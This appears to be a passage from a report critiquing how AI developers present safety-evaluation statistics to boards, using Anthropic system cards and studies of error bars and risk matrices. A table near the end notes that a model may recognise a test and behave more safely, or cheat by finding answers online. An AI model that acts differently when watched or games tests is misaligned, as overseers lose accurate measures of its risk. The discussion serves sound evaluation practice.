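Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The method can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has been run on, but the estimate is less certain when there are fewer of them. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic fitted the method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

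Anthropic then plotted its successive best models by release date, split the plot at an earlier model and fitted a straight line to each part. The *slope ratio* is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means ability grew twice as fast after the split. The ratio matters because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

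With three different splits, Anthropic got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, so whether the result was above or below 2 depended on the split. To see why, suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the five models score 100, 103, 106, 110 and 118. For simplicity, each line joins the first and last models in its part of the split.

| Split at | Earlier slope (points a month) | Later slope (points a month) | Slope ratio |
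|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| Month 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Month 18 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 2.4 |

A later split makes the ratio depend more on the newest model. In Anthropic's case, the newest model also had the least certain score, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. The company published all three ratios, which is much better than choosing one.

The choice of benchmarks matters too, and Anthropic called it the greatest source of uncertainty. Suppose Model X scores 90 in coding and 60 in biology, while Model Y scores 80 and 75. With equal weights, Y leads by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts for more than 60% of the total, X leads. The AECI has no explicit weights, but adding more coding benchmarks has a similar effect to giving coding more weight. Anthropic's error bars come from repeating the calculation 100 times, each time with a different random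 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular tests, but if most of the benchmarks measure coding, most of each random selection will too.

The slope also doesn't show why progress sped up. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Its staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflected work done with earlier models, so it could not measure the new model's contribution. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that overall progress would less than double, partly because experiments also need computing power. Several of the model's research contributions that were first reported as major also looked smaller on inspection. Anthropic admitted that its most direct evidence, the interviews with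 staff, was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

By September, Anthropic had changed its interpretation of the slope. Later models were above the old trend by about the same margin as Mythos Preview, so the company concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump rather than the start of faster growth. When only one model has appeared since the change, a jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same slope ratio. Readers can see that ambiguity in a plot of the individual models but not in the ratio alone.

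### Runs left out and measures added

A developer can also change the impression a figure gives by choosing which results to include. The May card for Opus 4.8 includes a test that Anthropic uses as an early indicator of whether a model could help design new biological weapons. In the test, models predict how well RNA sequences will perform an undisclosed function and then design better ones. Each model made eight attempts, which the figure shows as separate points, but Anthropic disclosed in the caption that it had left out the points for attempts below the human median. It did the same in September.

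Suppose eight runs score 11, 10, 9, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 2, and the human median is 6. The five visible points, those above the median, average 9.4, while all eight average 7.25. Hiding the weak runs makes the model look more capable and more consistent. On a test of dangerous abilities this errs towards caution, and the board may care most about the best runs. On a test of safeguards, the same practice would hide the failures. Anthropic's figure also has lines for the mean scores. The caption should specify whether those means include the missing runs, but it does not.

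The new measure, a score for the top 5% of sequences, is more contentious. Anthropic's original prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and about 0 when its order is no better than chance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview scored 0.768. On the top 5% score, which Anthropic added later, Mythos Preview did better, scoring 0.214 to Opus 4.8's −0.029.

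Anthropic said that the new measure separates recent models more clearly, and that in practice a laboratory would make only the sequences that a model ranks highest. The first reason is weak support for a safety conclusion, because Anthropic had to see the models' results before it could judge how well the measure separated them. The second is sensible, but it doesn't justify this exact measure. A laboratory that makes all of the top 5% cares how good those sequences are and hardly at all about their order. A model could choose excellent candidates, order them at random and score close to zero. The average quality of the chosen sequences would be a better test.

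Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview in this field does not depend on the new measure. Opus 4.8 also did worse at designing sequences, whether judged by its best design or its median one. Mythos Preview scored higher in 16 of the 21 rows in Anthropic's table of biological tests, Opus 4.8 scored higher in two, and three were ties. Anthropic also continued to apply its benchmarks for "notable capability" to the original scores, so the new measure did not make them harder to reach.

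The company's explanations for the two exceptions still call for caution. It used the new measure to explain one. The other came from a test of evading DNA screening, where it attributed Mythos Preview's low score to a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach. Both explanations may be right, but researchers who look for flaws only in the results that don't fit will end up with a tidier picture than the evidence supports. The comparison mattered because Anthropic relied on it to repeat, for Opus 4.8, the conclusion it had reached about Mythos Preview after expert testing and trials with human participants.

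### Traffic lights and risk levels

A traffic light reduces a result to one of three colours. *The problem with red, amber, green* (Anhøj and Hellesøe, 2017) warns that managers who use such ratings react to random variation as if something had changed.

Suppose a developer marks a failure rate below 5% green, 5% to 7% amber and anything higher red. Each month, it runs 400 new prompts on a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5%. About 47% of the tests will come out green and most of the rest amber. The colour will change from one month to the next about half the time, even though the model stays the same. The traffic light can also hide a real change, since a rise from 5.1% to 6.9% leaves it amber.

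A risk matrix combines a rating of how likely an event is with a rating of how bad it would be, and gives each combination a colour. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that typical matrices can rank only a small fraction of pairs of hazards reliably, and can give a smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose "low" means up to 33 and "medium" means 34 to 66 on both scales. One hazard has a 34% chance of causing a loss of 34 units, and another has a 32% chance of causing a loss of 66. A typical matrix rates the first amber, because it is medium on both scales, and the second green. But the expected loss is 11.6 units for the first and 21.1 for the second.

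Cox also showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when more likely events are less severe. AI risks often follow that pattern, since rude or mistaken answers are common and a catastrophe would be rare.

Risk levels expressed in words can also hide information. In May, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The label had stayed the same while the company's estimate rose. In August the company changed the label to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. A director who saw only the labels would have missed the first change and might have misread the second, which reflected lower confidence as well as a possible increase in risk.

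A traffic light can be improved by adding a category for tests that can't settle the question. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range for the company's higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because scores were close to the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. That is more honest than a green light, but a board should decide beforehand what happens after an inconclusive result, or it may treat the result as a pass.

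### Keeping the summary short

Boards still need summaries. The Opus 4.8 card has more than 240 pages, and a director who tried to study every category, run and measure would probably miss the important ones.

Averages are also less noisy than the results for small categories. Suppose a model fails on exactly 1% of requests in each of ten categories, and the developer tests 100 prompts per category. The chance that at least one category will show a failure rate of 3% or more is about 56%. A board that looked only at the worst category would often investigate a problem that didn't exist.

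A summary can remain short without consisting of one number. For Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, it could have a single row:

| Overall success rate | Worst category | Range across categories | Previous Fable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4.1% (computer use) | 0.0% to 4.1% | 6.5% |

The row shows a large improvement and where to look for the remaining weakness. It should include the number of tests in the worst category, so the board can decide whether to ask for a retest. STREAM, a standard for reporting AI test results, includes a related request for means and maxima.

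A chart can show this too, with one dot for each category, a larger mark for the average and a line for the threshold. Adding grey dots for the previous model would show whether every category had improved or only the average. If the board wants colours, the developer can print the number inside each coloured cell and change the colour only when the result moves by more than chance would explain.

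An overall grade can equal the worst domain's grade, as it did in OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o. This stops a good result in one domain from cancelling out a bad one in another. But the overall grade doesn't change when another domain gets worse, unless that domain becomes the worst, so the individual grades need to appear beside it.

All of these designs depend on how the developer defines the categories. If it merged the category that has a 95% refusal rate with two that have 100%, the worst category on the chart would be at 98.3%, even though the model hadn't changed. A board can guard against this by asking the developer to keep the same categories across releases, and to show the old breakdown alongside the new one whenever the categories change.

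## How should uncertainty be drawn so that non-specialists read it correctly?

Every number in a safety figure is an estimate, and a plain bar does not show how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose an old model behaves safely on 160 of 200 tasks (80%) and a new model on 172 (86%). Two plain bars would suggest that the new model is safer. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* tasks is

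√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which is 2.8 percentage points for the old model and 2.5 for the new one. A designer can turn these into error bars in two common ways.

| Error bar | Old model | New model | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error either way | 77.2% to 82.8% | 83.5% to 88.5% | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 74.5% to 85.5% | 81.2% to 90.8% | Yes |

The same data look like a clear improvement in the first version and a tie in the second. A bar of one standard error is a weak confidence interval. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it includes the true value about 68% of the time in large samples, but only 58% of the time with three measurements.

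Neither version directly tests whether the models differ. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 3.7 points. The six-point gap is 1.6 times that, less than the 1.96 required by the usual significance test. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −1.3 to 13.3 points, so the new model could be slightly worse or much better.

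Readers can't reliably tell whether two averages differ significantly by checking whether their error bars touch. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb that two independent averages need to be about three standard errors apart to differ significantly. The exact figure is 2.8 when the standard errors are equal. Bars of one standard error stop touching when the averages are only two standard errors apart, before the difference is significant. Bars showing 95% intervals touch until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, so they can overlap even when the difference is significant. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports informal polls in which most scientists wrongly took overlapping 95% bars to mean that two methods were equivalent.

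One workaround is to draw 84% intervals. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether two such intervals overlap closely matches the usual significance test. But a board also compares each model with a threshold, and an 84% interval is too short for that, because about 8% of such intervals lie entirely below the true value. A better design shows each model with its 95% interval and, in a separate panel, the difference between the models with its own interval. To compare the models, directors then only need to check whether the interval for the difference includes zero.

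### Comparing models on the same tasks

Developers usually run both models on the same tasks, which can make the comparison much sharper. Some tasks are hard for every model, and when two models share those failures, the failures say nothing about which model is safer. The 200 results might break down like this:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 154 tasks | 6 tasks |
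| Old model unsafe | 18 tasks | 22 tasks |

Only 24 tasks separate the models, and the new model did better on 18 of them. If *b* is the number of tasks on which only the old model was safe and *c* the number on which only the new one was, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

With *b* = 6 and *c* = 18, the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 3.7. The six-point gap is now 2.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 10.7 points, so the scores that seemed inconclusive are fairly good evidence of an improvement.

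The gain depends on how much the models' failures coincide. If the failures were unrelated, the models would get different results on about 57 tasks, and the standard error would be back at 3.7. Separate error bars for the two models look the same whether or not the failures coincide, which is another reason to plot the difference.

### When a model never fails

The standard error formula breaks down when a model passes every test. The failure rate *p* is then zero, which makes the standard error zero too. The chart shows a bar of no height with no error bar, which looks like proof of perfect safety.

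A test without failures still leaves room for a real failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

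*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the upper 95% limit on the true failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. The rule gives a one-sided limit. The top of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at about 3.7 ÷ *n*, so the caption should specify which limit the chart shows.

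A designer can draw zero failures in 300 trials as a dot at zero with a line up to 1%, labelled "0 of 300". For one failure in 300 trials, the simple formula of two standard errors either way gives an interval from about −0.3% to 1.0%, but a failure rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives roughly 0.01% to 1.8%, so the simple formula nearly halves the upper limit, which is the figure a cautious board would look at.

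The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded in none of the 369 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule puts the upper limit on the attacker's success rate at about 0.8%. But the test had only 40 scenarios, and successes in such tests tend to cluster. If every attempt within a scenario ended the same way, the 369 requests would amount to at most 40 independent trials, and the upper limit would be at least 7%. The right limit is probably between these two figures, and a board needs the number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts to judge it.

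### What readers make of error bars

Error bars help only if readers understand them, and even experts often don't. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked people who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust an online figure until the difference between two averages with error bars was just statistically significant. Results from 473 respondents suggested that many had severe misconceptions and did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. If two equal bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time if the bars show one standard error, but only about 0.6% of the time if they show 95% intervals. Respondents also tended to overlook whether the averages came from separate groups or from repeated measurements, an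 issue that also arises when two AI models are run on the same tasks.

Readers may not ask what error bars mean. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that the researchers had not specified the type of error bar.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. Misunderstandings were common in every group. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all false by the strict definition. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference.

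That result makes the practical problem look worse than it is. One of the false statements was that the true value has a 95% probability of being in the reported interval. Strictly, the 95% describes how often, over many studies, intervals calculated this way contain the true value. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) considers this distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and a director who gets it wrong will usually make the same choice as one who gets it right.

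Misreading a significance test or a confidence interval could also change a decision. Lytsy and colleagues describe research in which 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. This supports showing boards the interval for any change in a failure rate, because they could likewise take "no significant increase" to mean no increase. The review also describes researchers who expected about 95% of repeat studies to produce an average inside the original interval. The correct figure is about 83%, so if a developer repeats a test at the same size, roughly one result in six will fall outside the first interval even if the model has not changed.

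### Bars, gradients and words

Some misreadings come from the bar itself. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) compared bars with box plots, gradient plots and violin plots. Their gradient plot is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. Their violin plot is widest at the most plausible values and narrows towards the unlikely ones. Across three experiments, 240 people recruited online each saw 36 charts.

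In the first experiment, 96 people saw an estimate, such as a candidate's share in a poll, and a red dot marking a possible outcome. When the chart used bars, they rated an outcome just below the estimate, inside the bar, as more likely than one the same distance above it. The symmetrical designs did not have this effect. On a chart of failure rates, this bias would be dangerous because it would make rates below the estimate seem more likely than those equally far above it. A dot with an interval should avoid the problem because it has no filled area below the estimate.

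The second experiment tested whether text could replace error bars. Two groups, totaling 48 people, saw bar charts with the margin of error written underneath, but only one group also saw it drawn as error bars. That group correctly judged whether the real result would probably be higher or lower than a proposed outcome in 91.6% of trials, compared with 62.2% for the group without error bars. The group without them was nevertheless more confident, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9. A developer that reports uncertainty only in a footnote may therefore make readers less accurate and more confident.

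The third experiment is closest to a comparison of two models. Another 96 people looked at polling results or similar data for two options, predicted which would come out ahead and rated their confidence. They chose the leading option 95.4% of the time, whatever the chart. But when the difference was not statistically significant, average confidence was 4.42 with bars and 4.15 with the other designs. Correll and Gleicher say the practical effect of this small improvement is hard to determine. Their results give a stronger reason to show uncertainty than to prefer one shape for showing it.

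### Precise averages and varied outcomes

A narrow 95% confidence interval can also mislead. It shows how precisely a study has measured an average, and shrinks as the study grows. A *prediction interval* shows where individual outcomes are likely to fall, and collecting more data does not shrink it to nothing.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested the difference with an imaginary game. Players slid boulders across ice against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

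The first experiment had 1,743 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Among people whose captions matched their charts, those who saw 95% confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, and those who saw 95% prediction intervals thought 67%. The first group offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars to rent it, and the second offered 50. A player concerned only with expected winnings would have paid at most 17.5. Giving both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap but didn't close it, with average offers of 72 and 54.

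Part of the difference came from the axis. The chart of confidence intervals covered only a few metres, while the chart of prediction intervals had to run from 70 to 130. In a second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, the researchers also drew confidence intervals on the wider axis. For the same small advantage, people offered an average of 88 when they saw the narrow axis and 70 when they saw the wide one, which was still well above the 52 offered by people who saw prediction intervals. Hofman and colleagues did not test bars of one standard error, but suggest that these could exaggerate effects even more because they are narrower.

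Most safety tests record a pass or a failure, so a prediction interval for a single prompt would show only that either could happen. The finding matters more for trials that score people, such as those that measure whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack. Suppose unassisted participants average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, and participants with the model average 54. With enough participants, the confidence intervals for the two averages would not overlap, but a person with the model would outscore a person without it only about 57% of the time.

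A board should not dismiss the four points as small, either. If a dangerous plan requires a score of 80 and the scores follow a bell curve, the share of participants who reach it rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. A plot with one dot per participant and a line at 80 would show this increase, which the average and its confidence interval do not.

Animation can also show variation. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars*, showed viewers individual random draws one after another, so that they could see how often one quantity exceeded another. Viewers compared two or three quantities much more accurately this way than with error bars or violin plots. In the boulder game, however, animation did no better than static prediction intervals, which are easier to print in board papers.

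### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may worry that wide intervals will make its tests look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) examined this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single number, some saw the number with a range, and some read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated how much they trusted the number and the report's writers.

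| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in its source, whereas the verbal warning reduced both. In the second experiment, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

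A board should trust a number less when it is more uncertain, as when a test used 40 prompts instead of 4,000. A greater concern is that readers may not notice how large the uncertainty is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's ratings of its uncertainty did not change significantly. They may not have known whether a range was wide because they had nothing to compare it with. A threshold line gives a board that comparison.

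### What developers draw now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new AI benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Arawjo writes that 16% conducted statistical tests, but the share may be lower, because a paper with error bars and no test would also have been counted. The review covered academic papers, so the figure does not describe developers' system cards.

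The evidence on developers is less systematic. Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, found in recent examples that error bars were becoming more common, but mostly showed one standard error or had no clear label. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus a standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, described its margins only as a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed its bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", which means resampling the results many times to see how much the score varies. Readers cannot tell from this label whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval, or what the confidence level is.

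The only 95% intervals Arawjo came across were METR's, and he found them almost too faint to see. His search was informal, and Meta's report on Muse Spark also contains confidence intervals. The STREAM reporting standard calls for a measure of uncertainty, which can be either a standard error or an interval. It is therefore essential to label which one is shown, because a reader who mistakes one for the other misjudges the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

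Arawjo wants developers to use 95% intervals by default, label them and preferably draw them as gradients. His gradient is solid across the 95% interval, fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and almost disappears at the edge of the 99.9% interval. For the old model's score of 80%, the solid part would run from 74.5% to 85.5%, and the fading part would extend down to about 70.7% and up to about 89.3%.

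The gradient suits boards that need a stricter standard than 95%, like the one in the earlier example that should delay a model if there is about a 1% chance that it is over the threshold. A 95% interval leaves about a 2.5% chance beyond each end, so its upper end can fall below the threshold even when the board should delay. The gradient shows directors that values beyond the solid block are possible. But people judge shades imprecisely, and nobody seems to have tested Arawjo's version on readers, so the developer should also print the upper limit at the confidence level the board has chosen.

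### Which tasks does the interval cover?

Two analysts can calculate different 95% intervals from the same results and both be right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST (AI 800-3), explains why. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

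Suppose a model always passes 140 of 200 tasks, always fails 20, and passes the other 40 half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If the developer runs the same 200 tasks again, only the 40 unpredictable ones can change the score. With 200 new tasks, the score could also change because the mix of easy and hard tasks would be different.

| Runs of each task | 95% margin for these 200 tasks | 95% margin for all similar tasks |
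|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 point | ±4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 points |

Running each task more times can eliminate the uncertainty about a model's score on the fixed benchmark, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about how the model would do on similar tasks, which requires testing more tasks. A company that runs 200 tasks ten times each and treats them as 2,000 independent results would report a margin of ±1.8 points, which is too wide for the benchmark score and much too narrow for performance on similar tasks.

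Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work, that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a developer could truthfully report that its new model did better on the benchmark, but a board could not conclude that the model would do better on similar tasks.

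The report also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but depends on more assumptions about the data. It can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. This distinction could help a board tell a model with unpredictable safety failures from one that always fails on certain requests.

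Boards should usually see the wider interval, because users will not limit themselves to the developer's 200 tasks. The narrower one is suited to checking whether an update has changed a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tests. NIST wants evaluators to specify which accuracy they mean, but does not prescribe one formula for every evaluation. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and attackers may come up with very different ones.

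### Errors that no bar covers

Error bars show how much a result could vary by chance, but not how far a flawed test could shift it. Suppose software grades a model's answers and misses one in five unsafe ones, but never flags a safe one. If the true failure rate is 6.25%, the measured rate will be about 5%. With 40,000 prompts, the 95% interval would run from 4.8% to 5.2%, which excludes the true rate. Adding more prompts would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

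*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or similar measures, and describes several problems that these measures cannot capture. The network's ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guidance mainly concerns automated tests of ability, but many of the same problems affect tests of safe behaviour. For instance, if evaluators do a poor job of elicitation (the prompting and other work that brings out what a model can do), a dangerous model can look harmless.

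| Problem | Likely effect on the figure | What the developer can print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A dangerous ability looks too low | The methods tried and the gain from the best one |
| A faulty grader | The score is too high or too low | How often human graders disagreed with it |
| Cheating, such as finding the answers online | An ability looks too high | The share of runs in which reviewers found cheating |
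| The model recognises the test | Its behaviour may look safer than it is | The share of runs in which it mentioned being tested |
| A fault in the software that runs the model | An ability usually looks too low | How the result compares with other published scores |

The note should give numbers where the developer has them. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague warnings reduced trust without telling readers how large the uncertainty was. For an ability test, the note could read: "Lines show 95% confidence intervals for tasks similar to these 200. They do not cover grading errors (people disagreed with the grader on 6 of 100 answers) or better prompting, which raised the previous model's score by 8 points."

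Some of these errors cannot be reliably quantified. The network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of zero mentions does not rule out recognition. The developer can still say whether the error probably makes the figure too high or too low. A board that knows a reported failure rate is more likely to be too low than too high can leave a wider margin below its threshold.

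## Can a chart follow every rule and still mislead?

A bar and its error bar can both be correct and still report the result of a badly chosen test. The main argument against relying on chart rules is that developers choose the test, the comparison and the version of the model before anyone draws a chart, and those choices can affect a reader's conclusion far more than the axis does. The best evidence for this comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when thousands of people used charts to argue in public.

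### Misleading charts that broke no rule

Collections of misleading charts usually start with charts that someone has already complained about, as *How Charts Lie* and similar books do. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022) examined more than a thousand charts that people had reported as misleading, and most had visible faults. But such collections favour faults that people can see, and the paper notes that manipulated data is much harder to spot than a visual trick.

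*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) sampled ordinary posts instead. The team collected 2.2 billion tweets about the pandemic from May 2020 to September 2021, and used software and then manual checks to find 9,958 English-language posts with relevant charts. One researcher coded every post for design faults, such as truncated axes, and for reasoning errors, such as cherry-picking or treating a coincidence in time as cause and effect. The team counted a post as misleading if it used a chart to support an opinion and the argument contained a reasoning error.

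| Type of post | Number | With a design fault | With a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8,419 | 12.4% | Not applicable |
| Supports health measures | 517 | 10.4% | 62.1% |
| Opposes health measures | 954 | 13.5% | 94.8% |
| Promotes alternative treatments | 68 | 10.3% | 97.1% |

Design faults were about as common in neutral posts as in posts that argued for something. Among posts with reasoning errors, 11% had a design fault, so almost nine in ten of these misleading posts broke no design rule. The rate among the other posts was 13%. Only ten posts in the sample contained a misreading of the chart itself.

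A widely shared chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that most people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak had been vaccinated, and some people concluded that vaccinated people were spreading the disease. The chart was accurate, but most of the local population was vaccinated too. In a town with 900 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated people, if 10% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated were infected, there would be 90 cases among the vaccinated and 30 among the unvaccinated. Vaccinated people would make up three-quarters of the cases, although their risk was a third as high. The agency had warned about this in the text of its report, but people shared the chart without it.

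Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Viral Visualizations*, studied the people who made such arguments. They analysed almost 500,000 tweets from the first seven months of 2020, with more than 41,000 images, and grouped users into communities by whose tweets they replied to or shared. The community opposed to masks and other restrictions shared 1,799 charts, the second most of the six largest communities. The kinds of chart it shared did not differ significantly from those in the mainstream communities.

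The researchers also spent six months following five Facebook groups with similar views. Members questioned data sources, discussed the limits of models and debated how different designs would change a chart's message. Lee and colleagues concluded that clearer charts or lessons in reading them might not persuade these groups, because the dispute was about whose account of the data to trust. Their Twitter comparison covered types of chart, such as lines and maps, so it cannot show that the charts were free of distortions such as truncated axes.

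The study by Lisnic and colleagues also does not rule out harm from badly drawn charts. It counted a post as misleading only if the person posting wrote down a faulty argument, so it would have missed anyone who got an exaggerated impression from a truncated axis and said nothing. The experiments on truncation suggest that many readers do get that impression.

Developers also have more control over what their charts show than most people arguing on Twitter. In 58% of the posts that expressed an opinion, the chart was a screenshot from a reputable source, so the person posting it had not drawn it. An AI developer draws its own charts, so it may make more design errors, but it also designs the tests and chooses which models to compare.

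### A fair drawing of an unfair comparison

One comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview was unfair before anyone charted it. It appears in one of the figures with a reversed caption, but correcting the caption doesn't make the comparison fair. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that required a missing tool. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided making up a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

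Anthropic had chosen prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate because, as it explained in the May card for Opus 4.8, it wanted a difficult test for future models. That purpose is reasonable, but the choice puts Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage in any comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 2,000 of 10,000 possible prompts, and 800 of those prompts are the same for both.

| Prompts in the test | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
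|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| The 2,000 that A failed | 100% | 40% |
| The 2,000 that B failed | 40% | 100% |

The models are equally reliable, but the filter can make either look two and a half times as bad as the other. In practice, a model's answers vary between runs, so it may pass some of the prompts it failed before. That may be why Opus 4.6 did not fail every prompt in Anthropic's test.

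Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a similar effect in older language models. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy questions from four test sets, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all the models' scores, but a model scored much lower when it shared a base with the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining questions, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed answers. Their filtering method differed from Anthropic's, so the results support the direction of the bias but not its size.

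Opus 4.6 may still be worse than Mythos Preview at admitting that it lacks a tool. Anthropic doesn't give unfiltered results beside the figure, so a reader can't calculate how much of the gap comes from the filter. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the filter didn't target, avoided hallucinating 61.8% of the time. Mythos Preview leads Haiku by 23 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by almost 59. Even the smaller gap may be distorted, because models from one company may share weaknesses.

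Most of the six chart rules would not catch this. The bars can start at zero, have heights proportional to the results and carry correct labels. With 500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 would run from about 22% to 30%, which would make the unfair result look precise. The chart also seems to follow the rule about comparing like with like, since every model answered the same prompts.

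The rule on disclosing omissions comes closest to covering this case. Anthropic disclosed the filter in the text beside the figure but not in the caption. *Honesty & Hallucinations* repeats the scores and calls the improvement over Opus 4.6 "dramatic" without mentioning the filter. In the May card, Anthropic explained the "selection effect" more fully, again outside the caption. A rule requiring disclosure on the figure itself would cover this case, but someone checking only the drawing could not know that a filter existed.

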